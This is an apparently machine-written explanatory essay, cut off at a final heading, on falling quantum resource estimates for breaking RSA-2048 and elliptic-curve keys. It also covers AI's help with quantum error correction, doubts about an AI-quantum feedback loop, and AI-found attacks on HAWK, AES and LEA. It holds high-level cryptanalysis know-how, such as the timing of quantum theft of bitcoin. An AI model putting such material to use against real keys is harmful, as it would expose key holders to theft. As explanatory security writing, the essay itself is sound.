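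Elliptic-curve encryption is popular because its keys are short. *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2017) explains that the best known attacks on it using ordinary computers take exponential time, whereas faster attacks exist for factoring, the problem RSA relies on. RSA therefore needs keys almost ten times as long for similar protection. Short keys are a weakness against quantum computers, however, because a smaller machine can break them.

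### Why the machine needs so many qubits

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) estimates that breaking one RSA-2048 key takes 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1, and the algorithm uses these gates for most of its arithmetic. He assumes that about one in every thousand operations on physical qubits causes an error.

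He corrects these errors with the surface code, in which each logical qubit is a square patch of physical ones. Some qubits in the patch check their neighbours, and an ordinary computer uses the results to work out where errors have occurred. Errors corrupt the logical qubit only if enough of them line up across the patch. If the physical error rate is below a threshold, widening the patch a little makes the logical qubit many times more reliable. Above the threshold, the extra qubits introduce more errors than the code can correct.

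Each run in Gidney's design lasts about 12 hours, with a round of checks every microsecond and up to 1,600 logical qubits to protect. That gives roughly 70 trillion opportunities for a logical qubit to fail. He aims for an error rate of one in 10^15 per logical qubit per round, which gives a run a 93 per cent chance of finishing without such an error. To reach that rate, each logical qubit needs a patch 25 physical qubits wide, which takes up 2 × 26² = 1,352 physical qubits including checking qubits and spacing. Idle logical qubits can be packed more tightly, at 430 physical qubits each.

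| Part of the machine | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for waiting qubits | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 |
| Qubits in active use | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 |
| Workspace for Toffoli gates | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 |
| Whole machine | 1,537 | – | 897,864 |

The machine needs the workspace to prepare special "magic states," because the surface code cannot perform Toffoli gates directly. Each gate uses up one magic state. An attack takes about nine runs on average, or roughly five days in all. Gidney rounds his totals up to a million qubits and a week.

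### The falling estimates

Six years earlier, Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, put the requirement at 20 million qubits. They list older estimates of 6.5 billion qubits from 2009 and one billion from 2012, and caution that such figures are ballpark estimates with large uncertainties.

The estimate fell from 20 million qubits to under a million without assuming better hardware. Much of the reduction came from a 2024 algorithm by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, which works with small remainders and approximate answers so that the machine never has to hold a full 2,048-bit number. Denser storage and more compact production of magic states also helped. Gidney accepted a longer running time in exchange for fewer qubits. His machine has 95 per cent fewer qubits than the 2019 one, but the number of qubits multiplied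 by the number of days is only about a quarter lower.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing his assumptions about the hardware. Within a year, other researchers published designs based on different assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), a design from the company Iceberg Quantum, uses error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, get such connections by moving atoms with lasers. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of them at the French company Alice & Bob, use "cat qubits", superconducting circuits designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens.

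Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google (2026) kept the conventional hardware but chose an easier target, elliptic-curve encryption. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Both options need about as many logical qubits as breaking RSA-2048, but only around one-seventieth to one-ninetieth of the gates.

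| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, links between neighbours only, 0.1% errors, 1-microsecond rounds |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Same errors and speed, but longer-range links |
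| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | Same as 2019 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms, 0.1% errors, 1-millisecond rounds |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, as above |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with about 100 years between bit flips |
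| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About an hour | Cat qubits, as above |

The smallest machines in the table depend on the least proven hardware. Babbush and colleagues point out that the Iceberg design needs each qubit to connect to ten others, and that nobody has simulated its codes extensively or found an efficient way to decode their errors. They consider a flat grid of half a million qubits better understood and probably more feasible. The Iceberg figure also assumes hardware fast enough to complete each round of error checks in a microsecond. If each round took a millisecond, factoring in a month would take 9.5 million qubits at the same error rate.

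The atomic design assumes that each round takes one millisecond, but a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds per round. With only the 10,000 qubits in its paper's title, the design would need nearly three years to break a single key, roughly a hundred times longer than the ten days in the table.

The gap between what is assumed and what has been measured is widest for cat qubits. The main estimate requires them to go about 100 years without a bit flip, an unwanted change from 0 to 1 or back. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, Alice & Bob has measured an average of 44 minutes. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that with about an hour between flips, an extra layer of error correction would raise the requirement for RSA-2048 to 45,000 qubits. That is still few compared with earlier estimates, so a relatively small machine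 could break RSA-2048 even if the 100-year assumption fails, provided their design works at full scale.

Google's estimate assumes more familiar hardware, but outsiders can check less of it. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits in case someone used them for an attack. Instead they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve for most inputs, and this addition makes up most of the attack's computation. The proof doesn't cover the further calculations behind the figures for physical qubits and running time. If other teams also withhold their methods, published research will become a less reliable guide to the best attack.

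Researchers are still finding ways to reduce the demands on the quantum computer. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack on Bitcoin's elliptic curve into 102 shorter runs that each reveal part of the key. The largest run, measured as logical qubits multiplied by Toffoli gates, is 3.87 times smaller than in an earlier published design, so the machine can tolerate a higher error rate, but the whole attack takes nearly nine times as much work. The paper also proves that, within its limits on total work, splitting a fixed set of runs can shrink the largest one by a factor of at most 1.86, so any further reduction has to come from arithmetic that needs fewer qubits or gates.

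### How many keys a machine could break

Running time limits how many keys an attacker could break. At ten days per key, the atomic design could break about 36 elliptic-curve keys a year, while Google's could break more than 20,000. Web connections use fresh secrets, so an attacker would have to break each recorded session separately. A software-signing key, once broken, would stay useful until its owner replaced it. An attacker with a slow machine would therefore probably target long-lived signing keys and a few very valuable recordings.

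Thieves could use either slow or fast quantum computers to steal bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an old type of address whose public keys are permanently visible, so a thief with a slow machine could spend days finding each private key. A thief with a fast machine could also steal a payment before the network records it, which takes about ten minutes on average. By doing half of the calculation in advance, the machine could find the private key 9 to 12 minutes after the payment reveals the public key.

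### The machines of late 2026

The largest quantum processors have far fewer qubits than any of these designs. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a review of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, lists IBM's Condor with 1,121 physical qubits and an Atom Computing machine with 1,180. It reports demonstrations of between a few dozen and about a hundred logical qubits. Cain and colleagues cite an array of 6,100 trapped atoms, but nobody has used it for computing.

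The number of qubits is a poor measure of a quantum computer's power by itself. IBM calls its 120-qubit Nighthawk its most powerful processor, although its Condor processor has nine times as many qubits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) emphasises that a machine also needs low error rates, good connections between qubits and enough speed, all at the same time.

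Quantum computers are further from the number of operations needed to break elliptic-curve encryption than from the number of logical qubits. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a calculation with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates, the resource-intensive operations from which engineers can build Toffoli gates. Breaking a 256-bit curve takes 17 to 20 times as many logical qubits but at least 150,000 times as many T gates, even counting each Toffoli gate as one T gate when it actually takes several.

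Error rates have improved faster. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported that a logical qubit on its 98-qubit Helios machine made about five errors per million rounds of error checking. Google's Willow chip made 772 per million in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. The error rate on Helios fell about twelvefold each time the team enlarged the code, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37.

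Gidney's design allows one error in 10^15 rounds, a rate five billion times lower than Helios achieved. If every further enlargement also cut errors twelvefold, nine more would be enough, and each logical qubit would need about 470 physical ones. Nobody has shown that the trend continues that far. Helios's record is also only for storing quantum information. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reported that a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. Helios computes with charged atoms, and according to Babbush and colleagues, such machines perform basic operations 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than superconducting chips.

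### When such a machine might arrive

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he did not expect a sufficiently large quantum computer by 2030, but he did not want security to depend on slow progress. Craig Costello wrote in Asia Times in April 2026 that such a machine might arrive sooner than expected (reposted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN EXPECTED*, 2026). Pappalardo and colleagues thought in October 2026 that factoring RSA-2048 would become practical as a test of quantum computers "in a few years". None of them gives a probability for a particular year.

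Companies publish more definite dates. Quantinuum and IBM each aim to have a fault-tolerant computer, one that keeps correcting its own errors throughout a long calculation, by 2029. IBM also plans a 100,000-qubit machine by 2033 (Jacobs, *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*). IonQ, which builds computers from charged atoms, has the most aggressive schedule. The blog post *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward* (In Bitcoin We Trust, 2026) reports that IonQ plans 20,000 physical qubits and 1,600 logical ones by 2028, and that IonQ estimates 20,000 qubits could break a Bitcoin key in 26 days. The blogger doubts that IonQ will meet this schedule.

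The US Energy Department's target for the same year is much lower, at 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations by late 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). A machine that just met this target would have about one-twelfth of the logical qubits needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve, and could perform less than one-seven-hundredth of the operations needed. An attack in 2028 would therefore require a company to far exceed the government's target. An attack in the early 2030s is more plausible, but it would also depend on hardware that nobody has built.

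### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that demonstrations of quantum factoring have used tiny numbers such as 15, or relied on shortcuts that do not work on a real key. For example, someone who already knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can choose the starting number 34, which is one more than a multiple of 11 and one less than a multiple of 7. The square of 34 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so the period that the quantum computer has to find is only 2, and the quantum part of the calculation becomes trivial. The same trick works for a number of any size if its factors are already known.

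Ordinary computers can already solve small elliptic-curve problems, which also sets a high bar for a meaningful quantum demonstration. *Brace for impact* (2025) cites teams that solved a 112-bit problem on game consoles and a 113-bit one on a cluster of programmable chips. Breaking a 20-bit curve with a quantum computer would therefore be of no use to an attacker.

The sceptics also have good reason to distrust the estimates. Many come from companies that build or design quantum computers and benefit if their designs look close to success. The papers show that a machine with certain properties could break a key, but not that anyone can manufacture 20,000 or 500,000 qubits with those properties and keep them running together for days.

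However, the lack of factoring records by quantum computers is weak evidence that the threat is distant. Pappalardo and colleagues note that machines without error correction can perform only thousands of operations, while Shor's algorithm needs billions to break RSA-2048. Error correction would therefore improve for years with almost no factoring results, and then large results might follow in quick succession. Error rates and the number of operations a machine can perform reliably are better indicators of how close the threat is.

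Pappalardo and colleagues propose solving a Diffie-Hellman problem with a 512-bit prime and an 80-bit secret as a milestone that would be harder to fake. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, but a quantum computer would need every component of the attack on RSA-2048 to do so. The researchers estimate that this would take 208 logical qubits and about five million Toffoli gates per run. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve would take only seven times as many logical qubits and twelve times as many gates, so anyone still relying on elliptic curves when a machine reached the milestone might have little time left to replace them.

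## Whether AI and quantum computing speed each other up

AI is already helping researchers design the machines and circuits that such an attack would need. Some writers go further and claim that the two technologies speed each other up. *Q-Day Got Closer*, a blog post by h-ludens about the day when quantum computers can break today's encryption, describes a feedback loop in which AI improves quantum algorithms, better quantum computers make AI more powerful, and more powerful AI designs still better quantum algorithms. In cryptonewz's *AI is speeding up the quantum threat to crypto, security experts warn* (2026), Illia Polosukhin, a former Google AI researcher who co-founded the cryptocurrency project NEAR, similarly thinks AI and today's quantum computers might build the next generation of quantum computers, a process he describes as "feeding into itself."

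The loop works only if each technology helps the other. There is good evidence that AI helps quantum computing, but much less that quantum computing helps AI.

### Decoders that learn from errors

Error correction depends on a decoder, a program that uses the results of checks on the qubits to work out which errors probably occurred. In the simplest case, three qubits store one bit, as 000 or 111. One check tests whether qubits 1 and 2 differ, and a second tests whether qubits 2 and 3 differ. If only the first check finds a difference, either qubit 1 has flipped or qubits 2 and 3 both have. When each qubit has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping, the single flip is 99 times as likely as the double flip, so the decoder should correct qubit 1.

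Real qubits do not always fail independently. If interference flips qubits 2 and 3 together 2 per cent of the time, the double flip becomes the better guess. When it happens, a decoder designed for independent errors will flip the one unflipped qubit and corrupt the stored bit.

Engineers can program such patterns into a decoder if they know about them. A learned decoder is a neural network that learns the patterns from examples. Google's AlphaQubit, an early success from 2024, takes in the check results round by round and estimates the probability that the logical qubit has flipped. Google trained it on simulated errors and then on data from a real quantum processor. It made about 30 per cent fewer errors than a fast conventional decoder, and about 6 per cent fewer than a very accurate decoder that was too slow for practical use.

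AlphaQubit was too slow for superconducting chips, which complete a round of error checks about every microsecond. Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, reached that speed in late 2025 for surface-code patches up to 11 qubits wide, but Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 needs patches 25 qubits wide. Machines that use atoms as qubits are slower, which gives the decoder more time. *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms* (2026) cites a 2025 AI decoder from the chipmaker NVIDIA and QuEra, which builds such machines, and a 2026 paper on neural decoders for larger systems.

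AI can also help with calibration. Operators have to set the frequency of each superconducting qubit and the strength and length of the pulses that control it. These settings drift, and stopping to readjust them would interrupt an attack that has to run for hours or days. In 2025 Google researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to adjust the settings while error correction was running. The system used the results of the error-correction checks as a score to improve. When the researchers deliberately disturbed the settings, the logical error rate was 3.5 times as stable with the system as without it.

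### What AI did for the 2026 estimates

The best-known case of AI helping with code-breaking is the design by Cain and colleagues, at the start-up Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology, for a machine with as few as 10,000 atoms. Dolev Bluvstein, one of the designers, told TIME there is "no question" that AI accelerated the work (Ostrovsky, 2026, *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*). h-ludens quotes this remark and cites a Nature news report of April 2026. Briefly's digest of that report, *'It's a real shock'*, describes the alarm over the new estimates without mentioning AI.

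The team used AI mainly for error correction. One member, Qian Xu, had identified a promising type of code in which checks can connect distant qubits, and his colleague Robert Huang tried to improve it. Huang told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms were at first "about 1,000 times worse". He then tried OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that uses language models such as Gemini and Claude to improve algorithms by a process resembling natural selection. It went through thousands of ideas, and Huang says that without it the team would probably have tried a few and given up.

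According to Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), the language model produced a code that needs four atoms for each logical qubit, compared with 12 for an earlier high-performing code. It also found an efficient decoder. Ostrovsky puts the figure at three atoms. The large codes in the paper itself use about 3.5, not counting the atoms that perform the checks.

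People chose the problem, the hardware and the type of code, and spent months verifying what the AI had found. John Preskill, another of the designers, told Ostrovsky that humans were still the main drivers of the research. Cain and colleagues also took their circuits for Shor's algorithm from earlier work, including Google's.

The compact code helps explain the machine's small size but not its speed. The fastest version would need only ten days to break an elliptic-curve key, partly because it would perform up to 130 Toffoli gates at once. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing company, told Ostrovsky that it is "very easy" to shrink a quantum computer on paper by assuming better qubits. Mark Saffman of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who also works for a competitor, told Quanta Magazine that he would like to see 100 or 1,000 qubits complete a million rounds of error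 correction.

The evidence for AI's contribution comes mostly from interviews with the team. Ostrovsky reports that the draft paper did not mention AI and that the team planned to describe its use in a later publication. Outsiders cannot check Huang's factor of 1,000 until they can compare the design with and without the AI's suggestions.

h-ludens also claims that AI-assisted analysis of error correction produced Google's estimate of fewer than 500,000 qubits, but gives no evidence. Quanta Magazine instead attributes Google's advance to a more efficient way of running Shor's algorithm against elliptic curves. Google did take an interest in the method, however. Ostrovsky reports that Huang told a friend there about his results, and that a few months later Google advertised for a quantum researcher to develop AI-based "discovery pipelines".

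### Testing thousands of error-correcting codes

*Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (Liu and Marquardt, 2026) describes such a search in more detail. At each of 500 steps, a language model rewrites a program that generates error-correcting codes, and the new program produces 60 candidates. A separate program looks for weaknesses in each candidate for two seconds, then examines the best five for 30 seconds each. An archive keeps the most successful programs for the model to build on.

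The score rewards codes that pack in many logical qubits and have a large "distance", the smallest number of errors that can change the stored information without any check noticing:

score = logical qubits × distance² ÷ physical qubits

One of the best codes stores 121 logical qubits in 585 physical ones with a distance of 24, which gives a score of 119. Given the same number of steps, the best language model beat every run of two simpler methods, random changes and step-by-step improvement. But other researchers have designed higher-scoring codes of types that the search did not cover.

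When Liu and Marquardt simulated the codes with realistic noise, one with a distance of 12 had a lower error rate than the one with a distance of 24, so a high score did not guarantee a reliable code. In a separate search, they had the language model optimise the simulated error rate directly, which usually gave more reliable codes.

Mathematics and conventional search can do nearly as well. In *High-rate qLDPC processors* (2026), Bhardwaj, Ma and colleagues used theory to narrow the possibilities and then tested those that remained by brute force. One of their codes has 630 physical qubits and a distance of at most 20. Liu and Marquardt found a code with the same proportion of logical qubits and a confirmed distance of 20 that uses 585 physical qubits, only 7 per cent fewer.

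Researchers in the field are increasingly using AI. *OmniQEC* (2026) describes a system in which language models coordinate the whole design process, and reports that the resulting codes outperform two standard ones. *Quantum LDPC codes with design rate 1/5 and good performance* (2026) acknowledges help from language models with simulations, brainstorming and checking proofs. Such routine help could speed up research even when AI makes no discoveries itself.

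### A public contest to shorten the attack

In 2026 an open contest challenged people and their AI agents to find a more efficient circuit for adding points on Bitcoin's elliptic curve, the most resource-intensive part of a quantum attack on a Bitcoin key. Each entry's score was its number of logical qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. A program checked each entry, and anyone could build on the published results. More than 100 people took part, according to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026).

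The best score fell by 86 per cent, from 10.75 billion to 1.5 billion, by 26 July. That exaggerates the advance, because the contest started from a circuit much worse than the best one known. Google's unpublished circuit scores about 3 billion, twice as much as the winning entry. The contest task was also easier than the real attack, because an ordinary computer could supply one of the two points. A version adapted to fit into Shor's algorithm scores about 1.96 billion after allowing for its occasional failures, roughly a third below Google's figure. Long and colleagues do not claim that it is strictly better than Google's circuit, because the two teams count computing resources differently.

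Guang and colleagues used a circuit from the contest in their plan to split the attack into shorter runs. They combined it with a method that uses six symmetries of Bitcoin's curve, so one entry in a table of precomputed points can stand for six. With the same circuit, an older splitting method reduces the size of the largest run by a factor of 2.81 compared with their baseline design. Their own methods reduce it by a further factor of about 1.4.

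AI did well in these projects because a computer could test each proposal quickly and cheaply. Building and testing quantum hardware takes much longer. If a machine took three years to design and seven to build, AI that made design ten times faster would save only 2.7 of the ten years. But a better design can also let engineers build a smaller machine, which may save more time than designing it faster.

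### Getting data in and answers out

To speed up AI, quantum computers would have to make models faster to train or run. The first difficulty is loading the data. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, so in principle they can hold a billion numbers. But as Guang and colleagues explain, a quantum lookup in a table takes about as many Toffoli gates as the table has entries. At 10,000 gates a second, a lookup across a billion entries would take about 30 hours. Measuring the qubits destroys the superposition, so the machine has to load the data again for the next run.

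Large language models learn from trillions of words. At the same speed, loading ten trillion words once would take more than 30 years. Some proposals would avoid this delay with a quantum memory that could quickly look up many entries in superposition, but nobody has built a useful one.

Getting the results out is also difficult. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, but measuring them gives only 30 bits. A trained AI model may consist of billions of numbers, and even if a quantum computer could hold them all in its amplitudes, reading them out would take an enormous number of runs. Factoring avoids both problems because the input is a single 2,048-bit number and the answer is just as short.

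### When a quadratic speed-up pays

Many proposed quantum methods for AI offer only a quadratic speed-up, as Grover's algorithm does for search. A task that takes an ordinary computer N operations takes a quantum computer about √N. The saving grows with the size of the task, but each quantum operation is far slower than an ordinary one.

Suppose the ordinary computer performs 10^14 operations a second, less than a modern AI chip can manage, and the quantum computer performs 10^4. They finish together when:

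N ÷ 10^14 = √N ÷ 10^4

This gives √N = 10^10, so N = 10^20. The ordinary computer needs a million seconds, or about 12 days, for a task of that size, and it finishes any smaller task before the quantum computer does.

In general, the break-even time is the ordinary computer's speed divided by the square of the quantum computer's speed. A realistic speed for a 2026 quantum computer design is the number of Toffoli gates in an attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve divided by the attack's expected running time.

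| Quantum computer | Toffoli gates per second | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Cain and colleagues, about 12,000 atoms | About 4 | About 200,000 years |
| Cain and colleagues, about 26,000 atoms | 80 to 100 | 300 to 500 years |
| The illustration above | 10,000 | 12 days |
| Google's design, under 500,000 qubits | About 65,000 | About 7 hours |

Even these times are too favourable to the quantum computer, because they count one Toffoli gate as one ordinary operation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand Toffoli gates. If the task consisted of such multiplications, the 12 days would become about 30,000 years. AI companies also use many chips at once, and against 10,000 of them the original 12 days would become about 300 years. Adding more quantum computers would help much less, since Grover-type searches speed up only by the square root of the number of machines.

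With a larger speed-up, where the quantum computer needed only the cube root of N operations, it would catch up with a classical computer after ten seconds instead of 12 days. How useful quantum computers are for AI therefore depends largely on whether anyone can find such speed-ups for the kind of data that AI models learn from.

### The evidence on quantum machine learning

Some larger speed-ups exist. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme proved that a quantum computer can learn to sort certain data into two groups far faster than any ordinary computer, if the problem behind Diffie-Hellman is hard for ordinary computers. But they built the data from that same problem, and there is no particular reason to expect a similar pattern in text or photographs.

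A second result avoids the loading problem because the data are already quantum. In 2022 Huang and other researchers showed that a quantum computer could learn some properties of a physical system from exponentially fewer experiments by storing the quantum states and processing several together. They demonstrated the effect with up to 40 superconducting qubits. This could help scientists study materials and chemistry, and perhaps eventually design better computer chips, but it would not make a language model quicker to train.

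Other supposed advantages have disappeared. A quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method until 2018, when Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap by sampling the data in a similar way. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld tested 12 popular quantum learning models on 160 small datasets, and standard ordinary models generally did better. The quantum models often performed as well or better without entanglement, the quantum link between qubits, which suggests that their quantum features contributed little. These tests were small and simulated, so they cannot rule out an advantage on large, error-corrected machines.

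Huang remains optimistic. He told Quanta Magazine that once he had a working quantum computer, he would test it with Shor's algorithm and then try to use it to speed up machine learning, with details to follow in later work. A convincing result would need to count the time spent loading the data and compare the quantum method with the best one for ordinary computers.

### Help that runs mostly one way

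Nearly all the examples that supporters of the feedback loop give are of AI helping quantum computing, rather than the reverse. Alex Pruden, whose company sells protection against quantum attacks, told cryptonewz that researchers are using AI to improve error correction. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Briefing* describes AI as an accelerator for quantum research that is "potentially compounding progress".

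The strength of a feedback loop depends on the product of its two effects. Suppose that improving AI by 1 per cent improves quantum computing by *a* per cent, and that improving quantum computing by 1 per cent improves AI by *b* per cent. Each trip around the loop then adds a gain in AI that is *ab* times the previous one, so the total gain is 1 ÷ (1 − *ab*) times the original. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, the loop increases the original gain by only about half a per cent. If *b* were also 0.5, it would increase it by a third. The gains would grow without limit only if *ab* reached 1.

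These values are invented, but b is probably close to zero today, because quantum computers are too small and slow to help train leading AI models. h-ludens is therefore wrong to attribute the falling estimates to a feedback loop. Quantum computers could begin to help AI in the 2030s, most plausibly by providing data about materials and molecules. To have a stronger effect, they would need to load ordinary data efficiently and process it much faster than conventional computers do.

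AI can make RSA and elliptic-curve encryption fail sooner even if quantum computers never improve AI. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 survey, conducted before the AI-assisted designs of 2026, that estimated a 39 per cent chance of a quantum computer able to break encryption within ten years. About a week after the Oratomic and Google papers, Cloudflare moved its deadline for preparing for such a machine forward to 2029.

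## AI models against post-quantum encryption in 2026

Preparing for such a machine means switching to post-quantum methods, mainly ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on lattice problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. In 2026 AI models found new attacks on lattice methods. One attack led a team to withdraw its candidate for a new signature standard. Another weakened the theory behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but using it to break either one would take far too much computation.

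### Hiding a secret in noisy equations

Lattice encryption hides a secret in equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is the pair x = 23 and y = 41, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The owner publishes four equations:

- 17x + 52y ≈ 24
- 68x + 35y ≈ 97
- 44x + 79y ≈ 53
- 91x + 26y ≈ 59

The exact answers are 23, 99, 51 and 59. The owner has added small random errors of 1, −2, 2 and 0.

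Without the errors, anyone could find the secret from the first two equations with school algebra. With them, the same algebra gives x = 44 and y = 63, which is completely wrong, because solving the equations multiplies the errors by large numbers. An attacker could still try all 10,000 possible pairs, since only the true one fits every equation to within 2. But ML-KEM has at least 512 unknowns, far too many to try every combination. Cryptographers call the problem of finding the secret despite the errors "learning with errors", or LWE.

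Anyone can use the published equations to encrypt a bit. The sender adds up a random selection of them, such as the first and third, which gives 61x + 31y ≈ 77. To send a 0, she leaves 77 unchanged. To send a 1, she adds 50, which makes it 27, and transmits the numbers 61, 31 and 27. The owner calculates 61 × 23 + 31 × 41, which ends in 74, and subtracts 74 from 27 to get 53. The result is close to 50 rather than 0, so the bit is 1.

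The four published answers form a point in four dimensions, (24, 97, 53, 59). Every choice of x and y, with any multiples of 100 added, gives a point on a regular grid, called a lattice. The true secret gives (23, 99, 51, 59), which is three units from the published point. Anyone who can find the nearest grid point can therefore find the secret.

That is easy in two dimensions but very hard in hundreds. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of a lattice of all the points reachable by adding and subtracting copies of the steps [3, 2] and [1, 4]. Subtracting the second from the first gives the shortest step in this lattice, [2, −2]. The steps [4, 6] and [7, 8] generate the same lattice, but the shortest step is harder to spot from them because it takes two copies of [7, 8] minus three of [4, 6]. Attacks on lattice encryption mostly try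 to turn long, nearly parallel steps like these into short ones.

### What structure adds

With 512 unknowns and 512 equations, the owner needs 262,144 coefficients. ML-KEM and ML-DSA save space and time by building most of them from a few. In a version with four unknowns, the first row might be 17, 52, 68, 35. Each later row shifts the one above it to the right and brings the last number round to the front with its sign changed:

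- 17, 52, 68, 35
- −35, 17, 52, 68
- −68, −35, 17, 52
- −52, −68, −35, 17

The standards use blocks of this kind with rows of n = 256 numbers. The smallest version of ML-KEM, ML-KEM-512, arranges its blocks in a two-by-two grid, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients. The larger versions use three-by-three and four-by-four grids. The rank, k, is the number of blocks along each side. Cryptographers call the problem Ring-LWE when there is one block and Module-LWE when there are several.

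An attacker might be able to exploit the repetition. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who has long warned about structured lattices, noted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that Craig Gentry's system for computing on encrypted data is vulnerable to a fast quantum attack if it uses the same kind of structure as ML-KEM. But that system rests on a different lattice problem, and the attack does not carry over to ML-KEM. An evaluation by the security company PQShield (2026) found that, at the ranks ML-KEM uses, attacks exploiting the structure did no better than general ones.

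### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for an additional post-quantum signature standard. It had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. According to The Hacker News (2026), it was the only lattice method among the nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026. Its security relied on how hard it is to find a hidden transformation that turns one lattice into another.

The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a suitable symmetry of the lattice would make this easier. A symmetry is a movement that leaves the lattice looking the same, such as a quarter-turn of a square grid. Nobody had established whether an attacker could find a useful one for HAWK. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found one.

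The attack roughly halves the effective length of a HAWK key. For HAWK-256, a small version meant for researchers to try to break, it cuts the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The two versions intended for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to break. Restoring their original security would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News.

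The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and check the attack. Several copies worked in parallel, and one made the crucial idea work after another had rejected it as infeasible. The researcher supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. HAWK's designers could verify the attack without relying on Anthropic, because it runs from start to finish on an ordinary computer and either recovers the key or fails.

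### Seven rounds of AES

The July announcement also covered AES, the symmetric cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version.

The older attack builds a large table in advance and then looks up values in it, repeating one stage for each of 256 guesses. The model devised a way to label the entries so that the labels are the same whichever guess is right, and the attacker no longer has to guess. The labels take longer to compute, but other savings make the new attack 200 to 800 times faster overall.

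The attack is still useless in practice. The attacker needs the encrypted versions of 2^105 messages of her choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion a second. It also does not extend to all ten rounds.

The AES result shows more about how AI might change code-breaking. In early runs, the model concluded that there was nothing left to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher then told it to look for new ideas, and later sent three short messages urging it not to settle for an easier target. It found the main idea three days after the last message. Finding the attack took about a week of AI work, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. They were not cryptographers, and specialists would probably have been quicker. Nobody could confirm the attack by running it, which was possible with HAWK.

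The model also found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier one needed 2^86 steps. Anthropic announced this result before it had finished analysing it. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the July findings early results but "definitely something to watch".

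### The November papers

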